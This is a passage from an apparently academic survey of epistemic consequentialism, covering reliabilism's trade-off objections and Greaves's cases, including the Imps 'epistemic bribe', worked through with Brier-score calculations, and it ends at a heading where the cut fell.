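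The verdict on the man's belief depends on how broadly we describe his process. If his process is judging whether numbers up to a million are prime, he is right 92% of the time. If it is judging whether numbers from 1 to 9 are prime, he is right 56% of the time, and if it is judging whether 7 is prime, he is always wrong. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn add that he might use a much broader process to judge all sorts of mathematical properties, with primeness the only one for which it gives the same answer every time. We could then infer little about the reliability of that process from the rarity of primes. They doubt that people have processes devoted only to primes, but they grant Berker this assumption.

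The problem also affects one of Berker's other cases, which doesn't involve a trade-off between propositions. A chess master is seriously ill. She has a 90% chance of recovering if she believes she will recover and a 10% chance if she doesn't, but she knows nothing about this effect. She stubbornly believes she will recover. Her process is unreliable if it is described as clinging to a belief regardless of the evidence, but reliable if it is described as forming beliefs about her own recovery, because such beliefs tend to make themselves true. On the second description, Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn are willing to call her belief justified, and they compare her to a judge who believes a defendant will be sentenced because the judge is going to pass the sentence.

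Goldman replied to Berker in 2015 by trying to exclude the prime-number process from the theory. Berker describes four of Goldman's arguments and answers each.

Goldman's simplest argument is that people would mostly apply the process to small numbers, many of which are prime. Berker responds by limiting the process to numbers of three to thirty digits. The upper limit avoids the problem that infinitely many numbers can't all have the same chance of coming up. But nine in ten of the numbers in this range have exactly thirty digits, and hardly anyone ever thinks about a number that long. In *Is Reliabilism a Form of Consequentialism?*, Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij similarly find it implausible that anyone would be as likely to wonder about 73,046,482,192,753 as about 53, and suggest that this is why the verdict on 7 seems odd.

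Goldman also distinguishes processes, which are part of a person's native psychology, from methods, which people learn. The man seems to be following a method, and Goldman's theory assesses beliefs formed by methods differently. Berker answers that we can imagine a man born with the habit, whose belief would seem no better.

Goldman's most promising argument is that a relevant process must be content-neutral, meaning that it isn't restricted to a particular subject. He introduced this condition to exclude processes such as believing whatever the Pope asserts. Berker considers three ways to define it:

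- If the process must accept inputs with any content, the condition excludes vision and trusting other people's reports, which Goldman himself counts as relevant processes. It doesn't clearly exclude the prime-number process, because Berker hasn't specified its inputs.
- If the process must also be able to produce beliefs with any content, almost nothing except deduction qualifies.
- If the process only has to deal with many different subjects, Berker can add some unrelated propositions that the man always gets right.

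Finally, Goldman appeals to his theory that people judge beliefs by comparing them with a mental list of approved processes. Berker points out that this theory explains how people judge whether beliefs are justified, not what makes beliefs justified.

Berker's revisions preserve the example, but they make the process less and less like anything in a human mind. A process that judges every number not to be prime and also gives correct answers about a random assortment of other matters looks like several processes under one name. A reliabilist would like to exclude it for that reason, but she first needs a principled way to tell one process from another, and finding one is the generality problem. Both sides say that their arguments don't depend on this problem. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn think that if it is a problem, it is one for every theory of justification, and Berker doesn't want to rely on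 a difficulty that many consequentialist theories don't share. Yet it is hard to see how we could decide whether the prime-number case succeeds without solving the generality problem.

### Two meanings of "consequentialism"

Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij also question the general argument behind such cases. The argument is that consequentialists approve of objectionable trade-offs, reliabilists are consequentialists, and so reliabilists approve of objectionable trade-offs. They claim that no single plausible meaning of "consequentialism" makes both premises true.

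In one sense of the term, consequentialists reject side-constraints, so they never forbid an option that would have the best consequences. Such a theory would permit the surgeon to kill. But reliabilists are not consequentialists in this sense, because they do accept constraints of this kind. They say that a lucky guess is unjustified even if it would lead to many true beliefs, because guessing is unreliable.

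In another sense, a theory is consequentialist if it makes rightness depend only on the goodness of consequences of some kind. Reliabilism qualifies because it makes justification depend on the truth of the beliefs a process produces. But such theories don't have to permit trade-offs. Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij describe one on which a belief is justified if it has the most epistemic value, counting only the value of the belief itself. This theory faces Maitzen's objection, but it never allows a gain on one proposition to make up for a loss on another.

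They also consider the idea that consequentialists always permit people to bring about the most good. Reliabilists don't accept this either. In a world where every process is unreliable, the least unreliable one gives the best results available, but the beliefs it produces are still unjustified.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that reliabilists must face the objection simply because they are consequentialists, but Berker's case against reliabilism is more specific. The constraints that Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij describe apply to beliefs. They prevent a belief's later benefits from justifying it, but still allow a process's success with some propositions to make up for its failure with others, which is what Berker objects to in the prime-number case. Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij admit that a theory with side-constraints may still permit some trade-offs, and claim only that the ones reliabilists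 permit are harmless. Their defence therefore still depends on whether the belief about 7 is justified.

### Why obey the constraint?

Three years later, the same two philosophers used this defence to argue against reliabilism. *Why No True Reliabilist Should Endorse Reliabilism* (Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn 2020) argues that reliabilists avoid the trade-offs only by accepting a constraint they have no reason to accept. Reliabilists want beliefs to be justified because true belief is good and justified beliefs are usually true. They also think people should not hold unjustified beliefs, but sometimes an unjustified belief would lead to more true beliefs.

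Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn use the example of climate change. Many people accept or deny it because they believe whatever fits with their political group. This process is unreliable, since rival groups believe incompatible things. But research by Dan Kahan and others suggests that communicators can bring deniers closer to the truth by presenting the science in a way that suits deniers' values, or through experts they already trust. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn think this might be the only practical way to change deniers' minds. Reliabilists must say that people should not form beliefs in this way, even though the beliefs would be true and society would be better informed.

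A reliabilist could reply that the communicators are right to present the science like this, even though the beliefs that result are unjustified. Reliabilism is a theory of individual beliefs, not of what society should do to spread the truth. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn accept this distinction but don't think it removes the difficulty. If justification is valuable only as a means to truth, it makes no sense to insist on it when it gets in the way of truth. They call this a kind of "justification fetishism". J. J. C. Smart similarly accused rule utilitarians in ethics of worshipping rules when they followed them at the expense of the happiness that the rules were supposed to promote.

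They consider several other reasons for being a reliabilist. One is that reliabilism fits our intuitions about justification best. But other theories fit them better, because which processes are reliable is an empirical question, and the answer is often surprising. Another reason is that reliable processes put us in contact with reality, and that this contact is valuable in itself. But a reliable process can produce a false belief, which gives no such contact. If only reliably formed *true* beliefs give it, then forming a belief unreliably now could still lead to more reliably formed true beliefs later, so the objection about trade-offs applies again.

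Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn conclude that anyone who became a reliabilist out of concern for truth should give up the theory and pursue what they call epistemic utilitarianism, which says that people should form beliefs in whatever way produces the most true belief in the whole community. They discuss Julia Driver's example of Conrad, whose arguments are so bad that everyone who hears them comes to believe the opposite of his false conclusions. Conrad is doing badly, since none of the resulting true beliefs are his. But if correcting him would leave the community with far fewer true beliefs, an epistemic utilitarian would say that he should carry on. The scientist's belief in God would also be acceptable if it led to enough discoveries. Epistemic utilitarianism therefore follows more consistently from a concern for truth than reliabilism does, but it permits the exchanges that Berker found absurd.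 Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn don't claim to have shown that epistemic utilitarianism is true.

### Reliabilism without consequentialism

Their argument assumes that people become reliabilists because they want to promote true belief. Sylvan denies that reliabilism began this way. According to his history, the reliabilists of the late 1960s and early 1970s, including David Armstrong, Peter Unger and Fred Dretske, were trying to explain knowledge, not justification. They held that a person who knows something, unlike one who is right by accident, has a belief that is reliably connected to the truth. Armstrong presented his version in a book on the metaphysics of mind, as part of an account of what kind of mental state knowledge is. Such an account doesn't require consequentialism any more than the theory that seeing a tree involves the tree causing a visual experience does.

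In his 1979 paper, Goldman treated justification as a normative matter and mentioned utilitarianism as an example of the sort of theory he wanted. But Sylvan thinks Goldman meant only that his theory and utilitarianism both state conditions for something to be justified or right without using normative terms. Goldman explicitly compared his theory to rule consequentialism in 1986, and Sylvan regards this as an addition that didn't fit the theory well.

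Sylvan argues that reliabilism doesn't fit consequentialism, partly because reliabilists count only a process's immediate results. Consequentialism is appealing because it seems irrational to prefer less good to more, and he argues, following Clayton Littlejohn, that this appeal depends on counting all the consequences. No consequentialist would approve of pressing a button that will start a nuclear war just because pressing it is pleasant. Even an ethical egoist, who cares only about how an action affects her, considers all its consequences.

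Goldman's treatment of inference also differs from consequentialism. On his theory, a conclusion drawn from an unjustified belief is itself unjustified, however well the reasoning usually works. A consequentialist about action has no corresponding rule, since she thinks good enough results can justify means that would otherwise be wrong.

Sylvan distinguishes which factors make a belief justified from why those factors matter. Reliabilists can say that reliability makes beliefs justified without claiming that it matters because it promotes true belief. They might say, for example, that truth is a standard for belief, and that a person who meets a standard by luck has not really complied with it. Sylvan develops an account along these lines, and adds that reliabilists who take this route also avoid the swamping problem, since they no longer say that a reliable process is valuable only because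 of the true beliefs it produces.

This is partly a dispute about words, since Dunn and Ahlstrom-Vij can use "consequentialism" for any theory on which justification depends on some set of consequences. But that usage doesn't explain why only immediate results should count. Their bookshelf example shows that the restriction makes sense when we want to know how well someone sees, but not why a person who wants as much true belief as possible should ignore everything she would learn from the book. Sylvan's reliabilist can explain the restriction, because whether a belief is true by accident depends on how it came to be true, not on what the believer learns later.

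The table compares the main versions of the theory.

| What the theory assesses | Grant-seeking scientist | Belief that 7 is not prime | Why give up extra truths? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each belief, by all its effects on the believer | Justified | Unjustified, unless it leads to enough truths | No need to |
| Processes, by all their effects | Justified if such grants are common | Justified if the process is specific to primes | Only to follow a process that is better in general |
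| Processes, by their immediate results, in order to promote truth | Unjustified | Justified if the process is specific to primes and nothing better is available | No good answer |
| Processes, by their immediate results, for a non-consequentialist reason | Unjustified | The same, unless the theory adds further conditions | Promoting truth is not the point |
| Beliefs, by the true belief in the whole community | Acceptable if the discoveries are numerous enough | Unacceptable, unless it leads to enough truths | No need to |

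Changing the reason for reliabilism doesn't by itself change the verdict on the man who thinks no number is prime. If his process is reliable and he had no better one available, his belief about 7 is justified, whether reliability matters because it promotes truth or because it keeps true beliefs from being accidental. A non-consequentialist might also require a justified believer to show some competence with the evidence. The man's belief would then be unjustified, but because of the added requirement rather than the different reason for valuing reliability. So if the case is a good counterexample, it also counts against non-consequentialist reliabilism, and Berker can't use it to show that the mistake lies in consequentialism.

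## Choosing a decision rule when believing something changes the facts

Accuracy-first theorists usually write about a pure observer, someone whose credences neither influence the facts nor give evidence about them. An astronomer's growing confidence that a comet will return in May doesn't change the comet's path, and it gives no evidence about that path beyond the observations she based it on. Berker's chess master is not a pure observer, because her belief that she will recover helps her to recover.

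The earlier calculation of the best credence on the Brier score relied on this assumption, because it varied the credence x but kept the probability p fixed. If p changes with x, a different credence can have the lowest expected penalty. Dominance arguments also need the assumption, because they compare two sets of credences against the same facts. This method comes from ordinary decision theory. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella considers rain and no rain, and both possibilities stay the same whatever she decides.

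Carr's *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* lists many ways credences and facts can be connected. In the television comedy *Arrested Development*, an actor auditioning to play a frightened prison inmate is more likely to get the part if he believes he won't, because his fear will then be genuine. A trendsetter can make something cool by thinking it is. People's beliefs about what they will do are also connected with what they do.

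### Four cases

In 2013, Hilary Greaves, who had defended conditionalization with David Wallace in 2006, published a set of cases that drop the assumption, including Promotion, Leap, Arrogance and Embezzlement.

In the Promotion case, an employee has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence, and she can't hide how confident she is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. Intuitively, she should have a credence of ½, the only credence that matches the chance it produces.

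In Leap, a man is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence matches the chance it produces, so it is not obvious which he should have.

In Arrogance, a man wonders whether he is arrogant. He knows that arrogant people tend not to think they are. If he ends up with credence x that he is arrogant, the probability that he is arrogant is 1 − x. The numbers are the same as in Promotion, but here his credence is only evidence of his character and has no effect on it. Again, a credence of ½ seems right.

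In Embezzlement, a woman has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague is very good at predicting what she will believe, and he had access to some files before she read them. If he predicted that her credence in his guilt would be x, the chance that he tampered with the files is x. If he tampered with them, he tossed a coin for each statement and negated it if the coin landed heads. Each statement is therefore certainly true if he left the files alone, and 50% likely to be true if he didn't. It seems clear that she should be certain of his guilt and have a credence of ½ in each statement.

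### Four ways to calculate expected value

Suppose a person has credences c and is considering adopting credences d. Let U(s, d) be the epistemic value of having d when the world is in state s, measured here by the negative of the Brier penalty.

The simplest formula is named after the statistician Leonard Savage:

Savage: the sum over states s of c(s) × U(s, d)

Under this formula, she scores d in each state and weights the score by how likely she now thinks that state is. The weights are the same for every d, so this is the formula for a pure observer. It goes badly wrong in Promotion. If the employee starts with a credence of 0.8, then by the formula her best choice is to stay there, with an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. But she knows that with a credence of 0.8, her chance of promotion is only 0.2, which makes the expected penalty 0.52.

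Evidential decision theorists change the weights:

Evidential: the sum over states s of c(s | d) × U(s, d)

Here c(s | d) is the probability of s given that she adopts d. She treats her own credence as evidence and asks how accurate she would expect to be if she learned that she had that credence.

Causal decision theorists object that evidence of a good result is not the same as a way of bringing it about. Their standard example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if he predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that you would also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the million is there. But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, so causal theorists take both. Their formula is:

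Causal: the sum over dependency hypotheses k of c(k) × U(k, d)

A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the facts causally depend on what she does now. For each hypothesis, she works out how accurate d would be if that hypothesis were correct, and weights that accuracy by how likely she now thinks the hypothesis is.

The fourth formula deals with the fact that deliberating can change a person's view of what she will do, and that this can be evidence about the world:

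Deliberational: the sum over dependency hypotheses k of c(k | e) × U(k, d), where e is the set of credences she supposes she will adopt

The agent supposes that she will end up with credence e, updates her view of the world on that supposition, and then repeats the causal calculation for every option. She may adopt e only if no other option then comes out better.

### What the rules say about the cases

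In Promotion, the proposition is true with chance 1 − x, giving a penalty of (1 − x)², and false with chance x, giving a penalty of x². The expected penalty is

(1 − x)(1 − x)² + x · x² = 1 − 3x + 3x²

The derivative is −3 + 6x, so the lowest point is at x = ½. In Leap, the chances are the other way round:

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)

This is zero at both ends and highest in the middle.

| Credence | Expected penalty in Promotion | Expected penalty in Leap |
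|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both cases, the person's credence is evidence of the chance because it causes the chance, so the evidential and causal rules agree. Under both rules, the employee should have a credence of ½, and the jumper should be certain, either that he will cross the chasm or that he will fall into it.

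The two rules give different answers in Arrogance. On the evidential rule, the calculation is the same as in Promotion and the answer is ½. On the causal rule, the man's character is already settled, so his credence should match whatever probability of arrogance he starts with. If that is 0.8, then by this rule he should adopt a credence of 0.8, but doing so gives him evidence that the probability is only 0.2. The deliberational rule avoids this mistake. If he supposes that he will adopt x, the probability that he is arrogant becomes 1 − x, and the best credence is then 1 − x. That equals x only at ½, so he can settle only on ½.

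The evidential rule fails in Embezzlement. Suppose the colleague predicts perfectly and the files contain ten statements. If the woman is certain of his guilt, he must have tampered with the files, and her best credence in each statement is ½. Her total penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she is certain that he is innocent, he left the files alone and she can be certain of every statement, so her only penalty is 1 for being wrong about him. Under the evidential rule, she should therefore believe that he is innocent, against conclusive evidence. The two options tie with four statements, and believing he is innocent carries the lower penalty with more than four.

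The causal rule avoids this because nothing she believes now can restore the files. Whatever has happened to them, she does better if she is right about his guilt. The deliberational rule gives the same result, and also ensures that her credence in each statement is ½, since she must take into account that she will believe him guilty.

| Case | Intuitive answer | Evidential rule | Causal rule | Deliberational rule |
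|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | ½ | Right | Right | Right |
| Leap | Disputed | Certainty either way | Certainty either way | Certainty either way |
| Arrogance | ½ | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Embezzlement | Certain of guilt, ½ on each statement | Wrong | Right | Right |

Greaves concludes that a variant of the causal rule handles most cases. No rule she considers gives the intuitive answer in all of them, because defying the evidence on one matter can sometimes cause a person to be more accurate about others, as in her Imps case.

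The Embezzlement case seems to offer the same kind of exchange as the grant-seeking scientist's case. The causal rule forbids the exchange only because the woman's belief can't affect the files. If the colleague were waiting to see what she believed before he tampered with them, her belief would affect what he did, and the causal rule would also require her to think him innocent. So the rule permits giving up one truth for several others, as long as the sacrifice would bring about the gain.

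### Whether the jumper should be certain

The argument for certainty in Leap is that only credences of 0 and 1 are sure to match the truth perfectly, as Greaves points out in a passage that Carr quotes. William James had made a similar observation about cases in which faith creates its own verification, where the believer saves himself, the doubter perishes, and both turn out to have been right.

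Carr uses a gentler version, in which a perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you will do it. She thinks you may reasonably have a credence of ½, for three reasons. You might have good evidence, from experience or even from a brain scan, that you are the sort of person who stays uncertain in such situations. What the teacher told you also favours neither success nor failure. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported complete confidence in success and complete confidence in failure, but nothing in between.

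The last argument seems the strongest. A consequentialist can explain why either extreme would be a good belief to hold, but not why a person should adopt it. Nothing she has learned supports raising her confidence rather than lowering it, and the two extremes rank equally under the accuracy rule. Certainty of success may look attractive because people want to succeed, but Carr notes that this is a practical consideration and should not count here. Certainty of failure lacks that appeal, and few people would say that a student with no evidence of failure ought to be certain of it.

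The verdict also conflicts with conditionalization. If the student's earlier credence in success, conditional on the teacher's claim, was ½, then conditionalizing on the claim gives her a credence of ½, which the causal and evidential rules forbid. Greaves and Wallace's proof that conditionalizing has the highest expected accuracy is still valid, but it relies on Savage's formula.

It might help to measure how far credences are from the objective chances instead of the truth. Every credence in Leap would then be perfect, so the jumper could adopt any of them. Carr objects that this still permits credences that conditionalization forbids, and that it fails in other cases. Suppose that whatever credence you adopt, the chance will be half a point higher or lower, except that if you adopt 0.79, the chance will also be 0.79. Only 0.79 would then match the chance, but that is no evidence that the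 proposition is 79% likely to be true.

A non-causal version of Leap helps show where the demand for certainty comes from. Suppose the man's credence doesn't affect his jump but is a perfect guide to how athletic he is, so his chance of success still equals his credence. Under the evidential rule, he should again be certain. But under the deliberational rule, if he supposes that he will adopt a credence of 0.6, the probability of success is 0.6 and no other credence looks better, so he may keep it, and the same is true of every other credence. A defender of the deliberational rule therefore has to demand certainty in the original case only because the jumper can make his belief true by holding it, which is also why the demand looks like wishful thinking.

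In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen argues that such verdicts also arise in ordinary cases. A student called Sony has to take a course in mathematical proofs. He will do well if he completes some unpleasant preparation, but when he is highly confident that something will go badly, he can't bring himself to prepare for it. His record shows that he has a 50% chance of avoiding such pessimism. Marxen thinks Sony should have a credence of ½ that the course will go badly, which has a Brier penalty of 0.25 however the course goes. If Sony were certain that it would go badly, he would almost certainly be right, and his expected penalty would be close to zero, so a credence of ½ is irrational on a consequentialist rule.

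Marxen considers this case better than Greaves's or Carr's because Sony's evidence clearly supports a particular credence, but that is questionable. If Sony has a credence of ½ and knows it, he isn't yet pessimistic, and he should expect to prepare unless he thinks he will lose heart later. The 50% figure applies to him before he knows what he believes. The handstand case doesn't have this problem, since a student who notices that her credence is ½ learns that her chance is ½ and has no reason to change her credence. Sony's case does show that the phenomenon is ordinary, since people's expectations about exams, interviews and illnesses often affect the outcomes.

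### Beliefs about one's own credences

Everyone's credences make some propositions true. If someone has a credence of 0.7 in rain, the proposition that she has that credence is true. Like the man with the daisy, she can gain accuracy just by keeping track of what she thinks.

Carr shows that consequentialist rules always require complete certainty about one's own credences. Whatever credence a person has in rain, she does better if she is certain that she has it. But psychology is an empirical subject, and people can get evidence that they are bad at introspection. It would be odd if rationality always required them to ignore that evidence.

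Savage's formula makes the opposite mistake. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that she will have a particular credence tomorrow. If she has it and is certain that she does, her belief about having it is guaranteed a penalty of 0. Savage's formula gives that certainty an expected penalty of 0.5, because it also counts the states where she doesn't have the credence. Having the credence but being only half sure of it gets a better score, 0.25, although it is guaranteed to be less accurate.

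This example illustrates Carr's main complaint about the standard arguments. Savage's formula rates a set of credences partly by how close they are to the truth in worlds where nobody has them, and that closeness isn't the accuracy of anyone's beliefs. So although the formula supports the laws of probability and conditionalization, its defenders can't justify it by saying that people should try to be accurate. The causal and evidential rules have that justification, but they conflict with the norms that accuracy-first theorists set out to explain. Carr would keep the norms and give up the idea that rational belief aims at accuracy.

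### Caie's incoherent credences

Michael Caie argued in 2013 that the conflict extends to the laws of probability. He prefers examples about propositions that refer to themselves, but his point also holds when your credence causally affects the facts. In Carr's simple version, your yoga teacher now tells you that you will do the handstand if and only if your credence that you will do it is 0.5 or less. What credences should you have in success and in failure?

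| Credence in success | Credence in failure | What happens | Total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | You succeed | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | You succeed | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | You succeed | 2.00 |
| 0.6 | 1 | You fail | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | You fail | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0 | You fail | 2.00 |

You succeed if your credence in success, x, is at most 0.5. The penalty for that credence is then (1 − x)², which reaches its minimum of 0.25 at x = 0.5, and your best credence in failure is 0. If x is above 0.5, you fail, and your total penalty is at least x², which is more than 0.25. The most accurate pair of credences is therefore 0.5 in success and 0 in failure. This pair violates the laws of probability because it adds up to 0.5 instead of 1. The best pair that obeys those laws, 0.5 and 0.5, has twice the penalty.

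This seems to contradict Joyce's theorem, according to which some probabilistic credences are more accurate than 0.5 and 0 however the world turns out. The theorem is correct, and 0.75 and 0.25 are such credences. If we hold your success fixed, their penalty is 0.125, compared with 0.25 for the incoherent pair. If we hold your failure fixed, it is 1.125, compared with 1.25. But if you adopt 0.75 and 0.25, you will fail, and your penalty will be 1.125 when it could have been 0.25. Joyce's sense of dominance ignores this because it compares the two pairs in worlds where you have neither of them.

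Caie concludes that if rationality consists in pursuing accuracy, it sometimes requires incoherent credences. Joyce replies that we should assess the act of adopting credences separately from the resulting state. He compares adopting credences to taking a pill that makes people take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theorists can advise someone to take the pill before the predictor fills the box, and still say she chooses irrationally when she later leaves the thousand dollars behind. Similarly, adopting credences of 0.5 and 0 may be a good idea even though they are irrational to have.

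Carr finds this fairly plausible for Caie's case, but it doesn't help with the original handstand. There the most accurate credences are 1 in success and 0 in failure, or the reverse, and nothing is wrong with either pair in itself. The only fault is that the student moved away from ½ without evidence, so Joyce would have to both approve and disapprove of the same step.

The handstand case is also better evidence against consequentialism than Caie's case. Every option in Caie's case has a serious defect, so it is only a weak objection to consequentialism that the option it selects has one. If you know that you have credences of 0.5 and 0.5, you can infer that you will succeed, and you then have reason to become more confident, which would make you fail. Carr calls such credences unstable. The incoherent pair is no better in this respect, since if you knew you had it, you could also infer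 that you would succeed, and you would wonder why your credence in success was only 0.5.

In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie doesn't treat the result as a refutation of the view that rational credences are those that seem to the believer to best promote the epistemic good. He compares the view to consequentialism in ethics, which is simple and principled and gives the right answer in most central cases. When such a theory conflicts with intuition, it is hard to know whether we have found a counterexample or made a surprising discovery.

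He worries more about a problem that also arises in ordinary cases. To calculate the causal expected value of an option, a person needs probabilities for the different ways its value might depend on her choosing it. If she can't entertain some of those possibilities, and isn't certain of others that rule them out, the option has no expected value for her. For example, a child might have opinions about rain but never have thought about credences. In some conceivable worlds, her being 70% confident of rain would prevent it. She has no opinion about whether she is in one of those worlds, so her credence that it will rain doesn't settle how accurate she would be if she were 70% confident of it.

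Caie argues that when options lack expected values in this way, a consequentialist must say that all of them are permissible, that none are, or that they can't be assessed for rationality. Yet a child who sees dark clouds and is confident that it won't rain is surely making a mistake. A consequentialist could calculate with an informed adult's probabilities, according to which nobody's confidence affects the weather. The child's credences would then have expected values, but the consequentialist would no longer be judging her by her own view of what leads to accuracy.

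## Offers of accuracy in return for defying the evidence: the Imps case

Of the cases Greaves published in 2013, only Imps is a problem for every consequentialist rule she discusses. Emily is walking through a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a nearby summerhouse, and each may come out in a minute. They can read Emily's mind, and each child's chance of coming out is 1 − x/2, where x is her credence that the first child is there. All ten will therefore certainly come out if her credence is 0, while each has a 50% chance of coming out if it is 1.

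Emily can plainly see the first child, so her evidence supports a credence of 1 that the child is there. But if she can bring herself to deny it, she can be certain and right about the other ten. Greaves calls this an epistemic bribe, an offer of accuracy about many propositions in return for defying the evidence about one. The grant-seeking scientist's case is similar, but Emily's evidence leaves no room for doubt.

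### What the bribe is worth

If Emily follows her evidence, she has a credence of 1 in the first child's presence and ½ in each of the other ten propositions. The first credence is perfectly accurate. Each of the others is ½ away from the truth whether or not the child comes out, so each has a Brier penalty of ¼. Her average penalty over the eleven propositions is (10 × ¼)/11, or about 0.23. If she takes the bribe, she is completely wrong about the first child and perfectly accurate about the rest, so her average penalty is 1/11, or about 0.09. With n children in the summerhouse, the total penalties are n/4 for following the evidence and 1 for taking the bribe, so taking the bribe gives the lower penalty when n exceeds 4.

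Compromises do worse than taking the bribe in full. If Emily's credence in the first child's presence is x and her other credences match the chances, her expected total penalty is

(1 − x)² + 10 × (x/2)(1 − x/2) = 1 + 3x − 1.5x²

This keeps rising from 1 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 1, so she becomes less accurate overall as she moves closer to what the evidence supports.

A different scoring rule might change the details. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for having credence 0 in a truth, which keeps Emily from lowering her credence to 0. But her expected penalty is still lowest at a credence of about 0.06, where it is 4.2, compared with 6.9 if she follows the evidence. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, point out that for any measure of accuracy, one can construct a case in which taking the bribe maximizes accuracy.

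Switching between the evidential, causal and deliberational rules does not help either. The evidential and causal rules both imply that Emily should take the bribe, because the children, unlike the colleague in the Embezzlement case, are still waiting to see what she believes. The deliberational rule gives the same answer, because she already knows how the children's chances depend on her credence and learns nothing new about that by supposing that she will adopt a particular credence.

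Greaves admits she is torn about the case. Emily has conclusive evidence that the child is there, but she knows that following it will make her beliefs less accurate overall.

### Scoring everything Emily is committed to

Joyce and Weatherson reply that the eleven propositions are cherry-picked, and that a consequentialist should also count Emily's credences in many others. Suppose she takes the bribe. She is then certain that the first child is absent and that Anna, one of the children in the summerhouse, will come out. She must therefore give credence 0 to the proposition that the first child is there if and only if Anna comes out. But the first child is there and Anna does come out, so the proposition is true and Emily's penalty for it is 1. If she had followed her evidence, her credence in it would have been ½ and her penalty ¼.

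Taking the bribe makes her more accurate about some other combinations, such as the proposition that Anna and her brother will both come out. To see whether the gains outweigh the losses, we need to score every proposition about the children.

There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, each a complete description of which of the eleven children are on the grass. Each proposition about the children corresponds to the set of states in which it is true, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ propositions to score. Joyce and Weatherson prove that if a person's credences obey the laws of probability, her average Brier penalty over all these propositions is 512 times her average penalty over the states. Whichever such credences are more accurate about the states are therefore more accurate overall.

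If Emily follows her evidence, she gives credence 0 to the 1,024 states in which the first child is absent, and she is right about all of them. She gives credence 1/1,024 to each of the other 1,024 states, one of which is true. Her total penalty is

1,023 × (1/1,024)² + (1,023/1,024)² = 1,023/1,024

If she takes the bribe, she gives credence 1 to a false state and 0 to the true one, so her total penalty is 2. Dividing both totals by 2,048 gives an average penalty of 1,023/2²¹ if she follows the evidence and 2,048/2²¹ if she takes the bribe, so the bribe makes her about twice as inaccurate.

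Over all the propositions, her average penalty is 0.25 if she follows the evidence and 0.5 if she takes the bribe. The second figure is 0.5 because she is certain of a false state. Half of all propositions have the same truth value in that state as in the true one, so she is perfectly right about those and perfectly wrong about the rest. Joyce and Weatherson show that no one whose credences obey the laws of probability can get a worse Brier score than this. Adding more children to the summerhouse makes no difference.

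They also prove a more general theorem, which covers any proper scoring rule that adds up the penalties for each proposition and meets three conditions:

- The penalty falls as a person becomes more confident of a truth or less confident of a falsehood.
- The penalty depends only on the credence and on whether the proposition is true, so all propositions count equally.
- A credence of x in a proposition has the same penalty as a credence of 1 − x in its negation.

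Suppose a person is certain of something true and gives positive credence to the true state. The theorem implies that switching to certainty in a single false state will always make her less accurate, even if it makes her right about everything else.

Their proof wrongly treats Emily as starting with credence 0 in every false proposition, but the result can be proved another way. Pair each true proposition X with a second truth, that either X is false or the true state obtains. After taking the bribe, Emily is certain of one member of each pair and gives credence 0 to the other. Before, her credences in the two add up to slightly more than 1. On a proper score that meets the third condition, credences of b and 1 − b in two truths are together at least as accurate as credences of 1 and 0, and Emily's extra confidence before the bribe makes her more accurate still. She was therefore more accurate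 about every pair of truths before she took the bribe. The same holds for falsehoods, since each is the negation of a truth.

### Smaller bribes

Joyce and Weatherson caution that this result applies only when a person has to become certain of a false state. They suspect that people can often gain accuracy by departing less drastically from their evidence. In their example, Ankita knows that one proposition has a chance of 0.9 and another a chance of 0.5, and her credences match. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second proposition will become certain and she can be certain of it, which would make her more accurate. Joyce and Weatherson question whether anyone can accept such an offer, and they think it is less obvious that accepting it would be wrong.

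This limitation is more serious than Joyce and Weatherson suggest, because it affects the Imps case itself. Greaves lets Emily choose any credence, but they calculate her score only for 0 and 1. The table adds some credences in between, assuming her credences about the other children match the chances.

| Credence that the first child is there | Expected average penalty, eleven propositions | Expected average penalty, all propositions |
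|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.227 | 0.2498 |
| 0.7 | 0.215 | 0.2495 |
| 0.4 | 0.178 | 0.2485 |
| 0.1 | 0.117 | 0.307 |
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.5 |

Even when we score every proposition, Emily does best if she lowers her credence that there is a child in front of her to about 0.4. The gain is tiny, but she has to take it if she maximizes expected accuracy, and she would then think that the child she is looking at is probably not there.

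More generally, if there are n summerhouse children and Emily lowers her credence by d, her expected total penalty over the states is

1 − (1 + d²)ⁿ(1 − 2d²)/2ⁿ

When n is 3 or more, some value of d above 0 gives a lower penalty than d = 0. So on this measure a partial bribe can be worth taking with only three children, whereas on Greaves's measure the bribe is worth taking only with more than four. Under Joyce and Weatherson's reply, a consequentialist may still defy her evidence, but only to a limited extent.

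### Whether to count every proposition

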